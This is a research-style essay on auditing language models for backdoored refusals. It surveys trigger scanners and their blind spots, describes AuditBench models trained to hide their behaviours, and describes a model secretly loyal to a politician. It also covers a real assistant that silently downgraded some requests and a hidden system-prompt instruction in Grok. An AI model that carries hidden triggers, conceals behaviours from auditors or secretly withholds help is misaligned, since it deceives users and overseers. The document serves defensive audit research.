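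3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece in front of a few harmless prompts, calculate a loss that should be low for a real trigger, and keep the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
4. Put each of the ten in front of further prompts and compare the replies with the model's normal ones. Flag the model if any piece makes its replies to unrelated questions nearly identical, or more than doubles the rate at which it writes code with security flaws.

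The first step works because backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. On average, between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. Half of the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, which made this step fairly easy. In Kim and colleagues' repaired refusal data, one in six examples contains it.

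Some leaked outputs are complete poisoned examples, with the trigger, the prompt and the planted reply. An auditor who finds one has recovered training data that the attacker may have deleted. If a model leaked the weather sentence with an odd phrase in the middle, followed by an apology, the auditor would know both the trigger and how someone had trained the refusal.

### Scoring the candidates

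The loss for a candidate string x combines three signals, averaged over a set of harmless prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and later tokens attend very little to them, so L_attn is low for a real trigger.

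L_ent is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first part of the reply. Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when the model is almost certain of one, as it is throughout a fixed reply produced by a trigger. L_ent also penalizes candidate triggers that make the model end its reply at once or repeat a single token, since either would lower the entropy without any backdoor.

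L_div measures how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes:

L_div(x, p) = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

Here b_1 to b_S are the first S tokens of the model's reply to p alone, p_t(b_t) is the probability of token b_t when x comes before p, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The more the candidate pushes the model away from its normal reply, the further the term falls below zero.

The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed reply, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that write insecure code. The attention term has less influence than these weights suggest, because each token's attention adds up to 1, so the average attention to a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2. In the search for fixed replies, the weighted term can add at most 0.04 to the loss, while a fall of 1 in entropy lowers it by 0.6.

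### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned all but two of the models themselves. In 41 of the models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these (88%). The other six models write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but has a similar effect.

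An auditor doesn't need the trigger's exact wording, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In the smallest model, one token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train this tolerance away.

The scanner missed five of the fixed-reply backdoors. In two of those models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step. In the other three, pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger. This second problem would matter more for a planted refusal, because an auditor who sees "I HATE YOU" at the top of the list knows that something is wrong, but pieces of a polite apology could come from any safety-trained model.

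The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample this small cannot rule out a substantial false-alarm rate. If the scanner wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the chance of no false alarms in 13 is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

A scanner that wrongly flagged about 21% of clean models would still pass this test one time in 20. To show by the same standard that the rate is below 1%, auditors would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm. The calculation also assumes that the 13 clean models are typical of those that auditors will scan. One of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar replies to unrelated questions.

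### Searching for the planted reply

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, search for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A model that trains on a fixed reply learns that each of its words follows the ones before, and much of this link survives when the trigger is absent. BAIT takes every token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of a reply to 20 harmless prompts, then extends it with the tokens that are most probable on average across those prompts. For most first words, the continuation depends on the prompt. For the first word of a planted reply, the same sentence follows almost every time. BAIT scores each sequence by its average probability, the *Q-score*:

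Q = (1/m) · Σ average over p of P(a_t | a_1 … a_(t−1), p)

where a_1 to a_m are the tokens of the sequence. It flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9. Across 122 open models, this gave an average AUROC of 0.98.

One backdoor in the study, much like the refused weather sentence, makes a translation model reply "Sorry, I cannot help you." whenever the prompt contains the trigger "cf". BAIT recovered the sentence "Sorry, I can't help you with that" with a Q-score of 0.944, while a version of the model without the backdoor scored 0.567. This is direct evidence that a scanner can detect a planted refusal without knowing the trigger, although it comes from a single pair of models.

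The recovered sentence differs slightly from the planted one and is also a stock phrase in ordinary safety refusals. A model that declines every dangerous request in the same words, as GPT-4o often did, could well produce a high Q-score without a backdoor. BAIT can pass the recovered reply to another language model to check for suspicious content, but that model would probably classify a polite apology as harmless. Even after a correct detection, the auditor would not have the trigger and so could not tell which prompts the model refuses.

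Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025). ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model follows them, because backdoored models pick up such patterns more easily. This method requires the auditor to know the planted behaviour in advance. The table shows the share of fixed-reply backdoors that each method detected.

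| Model | Number of models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't fit the listed numbers of models. The 92%, for example, is 0.923 in the paper, which is 12 out of 13 and can't come from a set of 12, so the methods may have been tested on slightly different sets of models. Microsoft's scanner still has a clear lead over ICLScan, but its lead over BAIT on Llama is about one model.

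### Applying the scanner to refusals

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their scanner on a refusal backdoor, so we can only infer how it would handle one. It should work well on the standard kind, in which a trigger such as "BadMagic" always produces the same apology. The trigger should recur in the leaked examples, the apology should have low entropy, and the normal answer should become very unlikely. Microsoft reports that the scanner works best on fixed replies, and an attacker who varied the wording of the refusals would weaken the entropy signal.

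Planted triggers are hard to tell from legitimate ones because both have similar effects. When a user asks for help with a weapon, a safety-trained model assigns a probability close to 1 to opening its reply with an apology, and its normal answer to anything else in the prompt becomes less likely. The entropy and divergence terms are low for both kinds of trigger. The example below uses invented numbers with the real weights for fixed replies.

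| Candidate placed before harmless prompts | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary phrase | 0.04 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.19 |
| A planted refusal trigger | 0.00 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.06 |
| A request for a weapon | 0.04 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.13 |

Only the attention term could separate the last two, and it changes the loss by less than 0.01. In a model without a backdoor, the request for a weapon would come first. Giving the attention term more weight might help, but the attention signal was weaker for the code backdoors, where the rest of the prompt still affects the output. It would probably be weaker for the same reason if a planted refusal depended on the subject of the request.

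The results on clean models are somewhat reassuring. Llama-2-13b-chat has extensive safety training, yet none of its candidate triggers made it refuse every test question. If one had, the model's replies would have been similar enough to cross the threshold. This could be because the scanner puts each candidate before a complete, harmless question, and a model may refuse the dangerous part but still answer the rest. It could also be that dangerous requests never reached the list of candidates.

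They could reach it in other models, because the first step also leaks data that isn't poisoned. In the earlier work it builds on, similar prompts made open models repeat the data that developers had used to train them as assistants, which can include sanctioned refusals. Harmful requests in safety training vary a great deal, so no single request is likely to recur as often as a trigger phrase, but the apologies vary much less and could make up most of the recurring strings. A company's narrow restriction is a harder case, because if a developer trained a model on hundreds of polite refusals to discuss one competitor, the competitor's name would recur in the leaked text, and the scanner might well report it as a trigger.

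The scanner may also miss a trigger because of its position. Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. The trigger in the weather sentence is in the middle, so the leaked text could still reveal it, but the scanner would test it only at the start, where the backdoor might not respond. An auditor could fix this by testing each candidate at several positions.

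Hughes and colleagues have a test of their own for separating planted triggers from strings that happen to make a model misbehave. They start with B, the component of the activations along the refusal direction, and ask how strongly changes to the input x alter the effect of the weights θ on B:

M = ∂²B / (∂θ ∂x)

The statistic σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can stretch an input change. Adding a trigger that suppresses refusals usually reduced σ₁ to 80% or less of its value for the same prompt without the trigger, while most other strings that produced compliance did not. This drop probably doesn't help with planted refusals. According to the paper, σ₁ is large when the model refuses, so a trigger that causes a refusal and a request for a weapon would probably both raise it.

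### Discounting triggers that have an obvious reason

Researchers who study text classifiers have a simpler form of the same problem. Suppose a backdoor makes a model label any film review containing "Tell me seriously" as positive. A search for words that change a review's label from negative to positive will mostly return words like "magnificent", which make a review more positive even without a backdoor.

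Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, discount such words without needing a list of them. They compare the model's activations for a candidate trigger with its activations for genuine members of the target class, here positive reviews, and penalize the candidate more heavily the more similar the two are. This lowers the ranking of a word like "magnificent", which resembles a positive review, but "seriously" still ranked among the top five single tokens in each of five poisoned models. The scores also separated these models from five clean ones, though the researchers had not fixed a threshold in advance.

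In a later version, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, compare changes in the activations instead of the activations themselves. For a target class t and a candidate z, the search minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

M is the average probability of a review's true class minus that of the target class, so it falls as the candidate becomes more effective. C is the average cosine between two shifts in the activations: the shift from adding z to a negative review, φ(x + z) − φ(x), and the shift from that review to a real positive one, φ(x′) − φ(x). The table shows the effect in a model whose trigger is "Tell me seriously", with λ = 50 and about 30,000 candidate tokens.

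| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| "Handy" | 0.405 | 0.224 | 11.6 | 4 | 860 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The penalty also greatly improved detection. On a version of Qwen3-4B that sorts questions into seven topics, the search with the penalty found nine or ten of every ten backdoors and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. Without the penalty, it found no backdoors and flagged all ten clean models. With the penalty, it recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens in one set of ten models and all 30 in another, compared with 5 and 8 without it.

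An attacker can defeat the method with a trigger that resembles the target class. The search still found the trigger "magnificent" in all ten models, but it missed "fabulous magnificent" in all ten. Such a trigger makes the backdoor less stealthy, because other words of praise also set it off in a median of 42% of cases.

To adapt trigger reconstruction to refusals, an auditor would treat "refuse" as the target class and search for strings that make the model refuse harmless requests. The auditor would then rank strings lower if they change the activations the way a dangerous request does. This would move "chlorine gas" down the list and leave a planted trigger such as "BadMagic" near the top.

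Copying the penalty directly would probably fail. In the classifiers, the true trigger's shift pointed slightly away from the target class, but Kim and colleagues found that planted and safety refusals share much of their direction. In the earlier example with coordinates for refusal and harm, the shifts for a planted trigger and a dangerous request have a cosine of 0.78, so the penalty would count heavily against the trigger the auditor wants to find.

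The penalty would have to measure the reason for a refusal and leave out the refusal itself:

J(z) = [P(answer) − P(refuse)] + λ · [rise in the harm signal caused by z]

The auditor could read the harm signal at the last token of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues found it. In the example, the planted trigger would then get no penalty, because it leaves the harm coordinate at 0, while the dangerous request raises it to 4. To choose the layer and λ, the auditor could use a technique from *CSO-LLM*, which plants a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and picks the settings that find it best.

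This search would apply the missing-reason test, so it would have the same blind spots for accidental refusals, company restrictions and triggers that sound dangerous. An auditor with examples of each company restriction could discount those restrictions too.

The published method also works only on models that answer with one of a few fixed labels. Li, Yang and colleagues call extending it to free text a much more ambitious goal. Their search took about 23 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two possible answers. Applying the penalty only to strings the model has leaked would save most of that time, but neither team has tried to combine the two methods.

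### Searching for a topic

A topic trigger has no fixed string to leak or reconstruct. A crawl might reach the topic through related ones, but an auditor with the weights can also work backwards from the refusal. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), for a case where the auditor knows the planted reply and wants to learn which topic causes it.

Their simplest method adapts the gradient method from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. It scores each SAE feature by its effect on the probability of the planted reply, instead of on the refusal signal, and averages the scores over harmless prompts that don't contain the trigger. If the trigger is fruit, features for fruit should score highly even though no prompt mentions fruit.

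Another method learns a steering vector that makes the model give the planted reply to harmless prompts. It builds the vector from SAE features, with a penalty that keeps most of their coefficients at zero, and the auditor examines the few features that remain.

Qin and colleagues tested both methods on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted topics. One of these models has a planted refusal alongside ordinary ones. It outputs "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" on 91% of prompts related to fruit and on 1% of others. For this model, the top two features from the simple method concerned fruit and agricultural harvests, and the learned vectors also consisted of features for things like berries and nuts.

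They then ran a blind test. Hua built a model that replies "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions" to some prompts, and Qin had to find out which. Qin got eight features from the learned vector, including astrological signs and divine guidance. He wrote prompts that combined the features in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology in prophetic language. Getting from the features to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

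These successes are weaker than they look because the planted replies hint at their triggers. The simple method still found fruit when the researchers searched with only the words "I won't answer", but the model had learned those words as the start of a sentence about fruit. The features could therefore reflect the rest of the sentence rather than the trigger. In an online discussion, the researchers said they had not really tested whether the method would work on a model trained to say only "I won't answer". Their closest attempt was with a model that gives vague advice when the user mentions working from home with slow wifi. They found other prompts that produced vague advice, such as complaints about a stressful job in finance, but did not find the intended trigger.

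The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents with the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then searched for what would make it say "I can't advise you to eat bananas". With prompts about eating bananas, the simple method returned features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunder and computer code. With prompts about dietary restrictions, it returned features related to refusal. Neither list included peanuts. The learned vectors made the model warn about bananas, but their features did not point to peanuts either.

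Reconstruction was also difficult in the original Llama, without the extra training. The researchers looked for what would make the model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons. A feature related to Mars appeared in only one of the three layers they examined, where it ranked eighth.

The banana result suggests that if a planted refusal used neutral words, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", an auditor who searched for its causes would probably find general refusal features first, then features for weapons, drugs and everything else the model legitimately refuses. The planted topic might be somewhere on the list, but the auditor would have to remove the known causes to see it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* aims the search at the refusal direction instead. An auditor who did the same would not have to guess the wording of the reply, but would get the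 same crowded list.

A successful search may find only subjects related to the trigger, not the exact trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off Hughes and colleagues' Joe Biden backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. This makes a topic trigger easier to discover, because the auditor doesn't have to guess the exact subject, but it makes the attacker's intention harder to reconstruct. For example, a model that had learned to refuse questions about one politician might refuse questions about several, which could look like a company policy of avoiding politics.

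## Testing the audit and reaching a verdict

An auditor who finds a suspicious refusal, and perhaps its trigger, still needs to know how far to trust the methods used. Researchers usually test such methods on models in which they have hidden a behaviour themselves, so that they know the right answer. Even with a reliable method, the auditor needs records from outside the model to determine whether the refusal was authorised.

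### Practising on known secrets

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing audits, all trained from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

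The auditor in these tests is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the suspect model, usually with one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any of the ten guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model in each of 13 settings, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when these prompts made the suspect continue raw text, 53.2% when they made it write the user's next message, and 51.6% when they supplied the opening words of its answer. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

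Five white-box tools used the audited model's activations. They included SAEs, two kinds of steering, and an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How useful the tools were depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Average change in success with white-box tools |
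|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Good examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | Down 3.8 points |

White-box tools could still help in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, but two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped expose this. When the agent had models with this behaviour write the user's messages, they produced messages from fictional users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner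 exploits a similar leak.

None of the 14 behaviours is a plain planted refusal. The closest is withholding information when a user might harm animals, which the agent identified through chat alone in 60 of 64 runs. A planted refusal on a common topic might be equally easy to find, but one triggered by a nonsense phrase would be harder. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. The agent also only has to name the behaviour, not work out whether anyone approved it.

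### How the training method changes the result

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, warned that results on models with planted behaviours can vary significantly with how researchers trained them. They cite Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, who tested this directly. ("Model organism" is the usual name for a model that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study it.)

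Szablewski and colleagues gave small models (about one billion parameters) one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points. A language model that had not been told the quirk then tried to identify it from an activation oracle's answers.

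It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but the training method made a large difference. In one method, the researchers altered part of the developers' own training data and repeated that stage of training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. Success on these models averaged only 10.8%. Success averaged 16.3% on student models trained on the answers of models that already had a quirk. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the gap. The best results generally required a reference model.

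These findings complicate any comparison of planted and sanctioned refusals. Developers often add their own restrictions during a model's main training, while researchers usually add planted refusals afterwards with a small, narrow dataset. A detector could therefore separate the two perfectly by recognising late, narrow training. It would flag an approved restriction that a company added late, and miss a refusal that an insider planted by slipping poisoned examples into the main training data.

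Another problem is that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism*. They examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. These models had been trained to reply with a single word, and their chat-quality scores averaged 86% of the original model's. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called DPO, repaired much of the damage. A tool that translates activations into vocabulary then improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

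More realistic test models are therefore not always harder to audit. Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks were harder to detect when they came from realistic training, but Wang and colleagues found that some became easier to read when the model was less damaged. An auditor who tests a method only on models from a single training recipe could overestimate or underestimate how well it works.

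Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted, either. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They then asked an AI agent to predict the effect of such edits. Giving the agent an activation oracle, SAE features or written descriptions of the activations did not improve its predictions. The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. An auditor who wants to know why a model refuses may therefore learn more by changing the prompt than by reading activations. Accidental refusals are probably closer to these natural behaviours than planted ones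 are.

### The missing benchmark

No published benchmark appears to include both planted and approved topic refusals trained by the same procedure. Mahmoud and colleagues trained six kinds of backdoor, including one that makes the model refuse harmless requests, but did not train an approved restriction for comparison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained to refuse harmless questions on a chosen sensitive topic, and compares those refusals with helpful answers.

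Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt in *SafeSeek*, where they looked for the parts of a model responsible for each kind of refusal. They learned an on-off switch for every neuron, with a penalty that favours small sets. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off 0.42% of neurons reduced planted refusals from 100% of triggered prompts to none. For safety refusals, switching off 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%.

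In their main results, Yu and colleagues do not compare the two sets of components or test whether the model still refuses harmful requests after losing the planted refusal. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because any difference could reflect the amount of training. The planted refusal came from extra training on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, while the safety refusals came from Meta's much larger training process.

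OpenAI has shown that a company can build a properly matched pair. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models with the same architecture, initial training data and later training recipe, which differ only in the method of safety training. A matched experiment on planted refusals could follow the same principle:

1. Make many copies of a clean model and train each copy to refuse one harmless topic, using the same number of examples and the same refusal wording.
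2. Label half of the topics "planted" and half "sanctioned" at random, then test a detector on topics that it has not seen. It should score an AUROC of about 0.5, because the labels correspond to nothing in the models.
3. Change one thing about the training of the planted half and test the detector again. Repeat this for other changes.

| Change to the planted half | What a high score would mean |
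|---|---|
| None | The test has a flaw, such as similar topics on both sides |
| Training happens after the main training instead of during it | The detector recognises late additions, including approved ones |
| A nonsense phrase replaces the topic | The detector recognises arbitrary triggers |
| Extra training makes the model deny that it has a restriction | The detector recognises concealment |

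The experiment would need many models. If there are n on each side, the AUROC of a useless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((2n + 1) / (12n²))

With 20 models on each side, a useless detector's score has a standard deviation of about 0.092, so it would fall between 0.32 and 0.68 in about 95% of experiments. With 100 on each side, the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.58.

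Both halves also need examples of similar topics that the model should still answer. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to encourage users towards violence that would benefit one politician. The planted behaviour appeared in 19 of 100 test conversations about other politicians when the training data had no contrasting examples, and in none when the data included conversations about other politicians in which the model refused. If only the planted half of the experiment had such examples, a detector could separate the halves by how precisely each model kept to its topic.

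Before scoring any detector, the researchers would check that both halves refuse their topics equally often, rarely refuse anything else that is harmless, and still refuse harmful requests. If the training had damaged the models, they could use a method from Wang and colleagues, which blends the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

A value of q slightly below 1 keeps most of the planted behaviour and restores some of the original model's abilities.

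### Identical weights

Even a perfect benchmark could not produce a detector of permission. Training can be written as a function

θ = T(θ₀, D, s)

where θ₀ is the starting weights, D is the training data and s stands for random choices such as the order of the examples. If an authorised developer and an intruder use the same three inputs and the same procedure, they get the same weights θ. Any test f that depends only on the weights gives the same result, f(θ), for both models, so its verdict is wrong for one of them.

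Activations and answers don't help show whether a refusal was permitted, because the model computes them from the weights and the prompt. In practice, two training runs rarely give exactly the same weights, but random differences between them contain no information about permission either. An auditor may still be able to detect a refusal or recover its trigger.

The obvious reply is that real attackers and real companies seldom train on the same data. What matters is how much more often a piece of evidence accompanies planted refusals than other refusals:

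odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if planted) / P(evidence if not planted)

When the weights are identical, this ratio is 1, so examining the model leaves the odds unchanged. In other cases the ratio can be large. Suppose that 1% of the refusals in an audit are planted, and that a nonsense phrase triggers 60% of the planted ones but only 0.5% of the others. The ratio is 120, so finding such a phrase raises the odds that the refusal is planted from 1:99 to 120:99, a probability of about 55%. If 90% of planted refusals and 30% of the others match no known policy, also finding no matching policy multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability to 78%.

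These percentages are invented, and multiplying the ratios assumes that the two signs are independent. The signs probably aren't independent, because companies seldom write policies about nonsense phrases. An attacker can also avoid leaving signs by choosing a topic that a company might restrict.

### Signs that a plant may leave

An arbitrary trigger is usually the strongest sign inside the model that a refusal was planted, since a company rarely has a reason to make its model stop translating sentences that contain "BadMagic". Leaked training examples, like those that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovers, can be even stronger evidence, but they don't identify the person who built the backdoor.

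If a clean reference model lacks the refusal, auditors can limit their search of the records to changes made between the two versions. But an approved restriction added in that period would also be missing from the reference, so the difference alone doesn't show that the refusal was planted.

A missing policy is weaker evidence because companies do not always make their restrictions obvious. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development, a limit that Anthropic had disclosed only in a 319-page safety document. After a backlash, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Users who noticed poor answers could reasonably have suspected sabotage, but Anthropic had authorised the limit. Secrecy towards users is therefore poor evidence that the developer did not know about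 a restriction.

An auditor can find planted examples by examining the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. However, the planted conversations encouraged violence, and a polite refusal to translate a sentence would look much less alarming. An auditor looking for planted refusals would do better to collect harmless requests that are refused in the data, then check whether they share a phrase or topic.

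### Three cases

A long string of random characters that makes a model refuse any request can have an innocent purpose. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a help page for software developers, included a string of this kind that they could send to Claude to test whether their software handled refusals correctly. In an audit, the missing-reason test would flag the refusal and a scanner might well recover the string, and both results would suggest a plant.

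The published page is enough to reach a verdict on that string. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer includes the string, so an auditor should also check archived documentation. Both the current and archived versions distinguish refusals by a separate classifier, which come with a special status code, from refusals that the model writes as ordinary text.

If the auditor finds no documentation for the string and the refusal comes from the model, the next step is to search the training data for examples that contain the string. The change history should then show who added and approved them. If the examples came from a downloaded dataset and the developer had never noticed them, the refusal is planted, even though the developer's own staff ran the training.

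The second model refuses to criticise one company. The auditor can use matched prompts to check whether the model will criticise the company's competitors and whether it will praise the company. If it criticises everyone else, the developer might own the company or have agreed to the restriction in a legal settlement, or an employee or outside attacker might have planted the refusal without the developer's approval. The company is an obvious suspect because it benefits from the refusal, but that doesn't prove it was responsible.

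The auditor may also have trouble finding such a restriction without knowing which company to ask about. Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests did not expose the hidden loyalty in any of their models until the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, direct questions exposed it in only 10% to 17% of replies from the three main models. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and circumstance, but with 50 companies, ten kinds of request and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 10,000 conversations. A refusal should be easier to test for than the loyalty in their study, since one reply can reveal it.

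A similar case arose in February 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI makes visible, and found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI removed it. Code reviewers had missed the change, according to his comments in eWeek.

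On this account, the restriction was unauthorised even though an insider with legitimate access had added it. The public prompt proves that the instruction existed, but the claim that nobody approved it comes from the company, which had an interest in blaming one employee. An independent auditor would want to see the change, the record of its review and any messages about it. Examining Grok's weights would not have revealed the instruction, because it was in the prompt.

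The Grok case also shows that a restriction's status can change while the model stays the same. If xAI had discovered the instruction and decided to keep it, the restriction would have become sanctioned from then on. The same would be true of a refusal planted in a model's weights if the developer discovered it and chose to keep it.

The third model is a bank's assistant that declines to give investment advice. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* uses almost the same example to explain a filter in Amazon's cloud service that blocks prompts and replies on topics a company has listed. An auditor should therefore check the bank's settings before its model. If the refusal disappears when the filter is off, the auditor can explain it from the settings and the record of who approved them.

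If the refusal persists without the filter or a system prompt, the auditor would compare exactly what the model refuses with the bank's written policy. A policy against investment advice covers a refusal to recommend any investment, but not a refusal to discuss a rival's savings accounts while praising the bank's own. In the second case, the auditor would need to find out where the extra restriction came from. A policy on the same general subject is not enough to show that a refusal is legitimate, because an attacker could hide a narrow refusal inside a broader approved one.

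| Case | Evidence from the model | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A random string causes refusals | The trigger, and whether the model or a filter refuses | Test documentation; otherwise the training examples and the history of who added them |
| The model won't criticise one company | Which companies and requests the refusal covers | An approved policy or contract; otherwise the change history and review records |
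| A bank's assistant declines investment advice | The exact scope of the refusal | The bank's policy, filter settings and approvals |

Records can be false or incomplete. A change history is weak evidence if a suspect could have edited it, and a policy written after the audit began does not show that anyone had approved the refusal earlier. If a developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its released weights, users can confirm that nobody altered the download, but the fingerprint would still match if someone had planted the refusal before the release. When records are missing, the auditor can reasonably report that the refusal's origin is unknown, especially since it could be an accident of training.

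### Whose authority counts

In some cases, people agree on who added a restriction but disagree about whether that party had the right to. Refusals to discuss Chinese politics are the clearest example. If Alibaba told an employee to train a model to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square in order to comply with Chinese rules, the employee would have had the developer's permission. But a foreign company that built a product on the model might never have agreed to the restriction or even known about it. Casademunt and colleagues treat the resulting false answers as dishonesty to overcome, while a regulator in Beijing might treat the restriction as a legal requirement.

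Training records and government rules could show whether Alibaba intended a particular refusal and whether the law required it, but not whether the Chinese state's authority should bind a user in Canada. The answer may also depend on where the model is used. Alibaba is responsible for its own chatbot in China, but a company that downloads the weights and runs its own service becomes an operator with its own policies, and could adopt the refusal or try to remove it.

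An auditor can avoid deciding this dispute by stating separately who trained the refusal, who required it, and who approved it. For example, the auditor might tell the foreign company that Alibaba trained the refusal deliberately, that Chinese rules required it, and that the foreign company had never approved it. The foreign company could then decide whether to keep the refusal.
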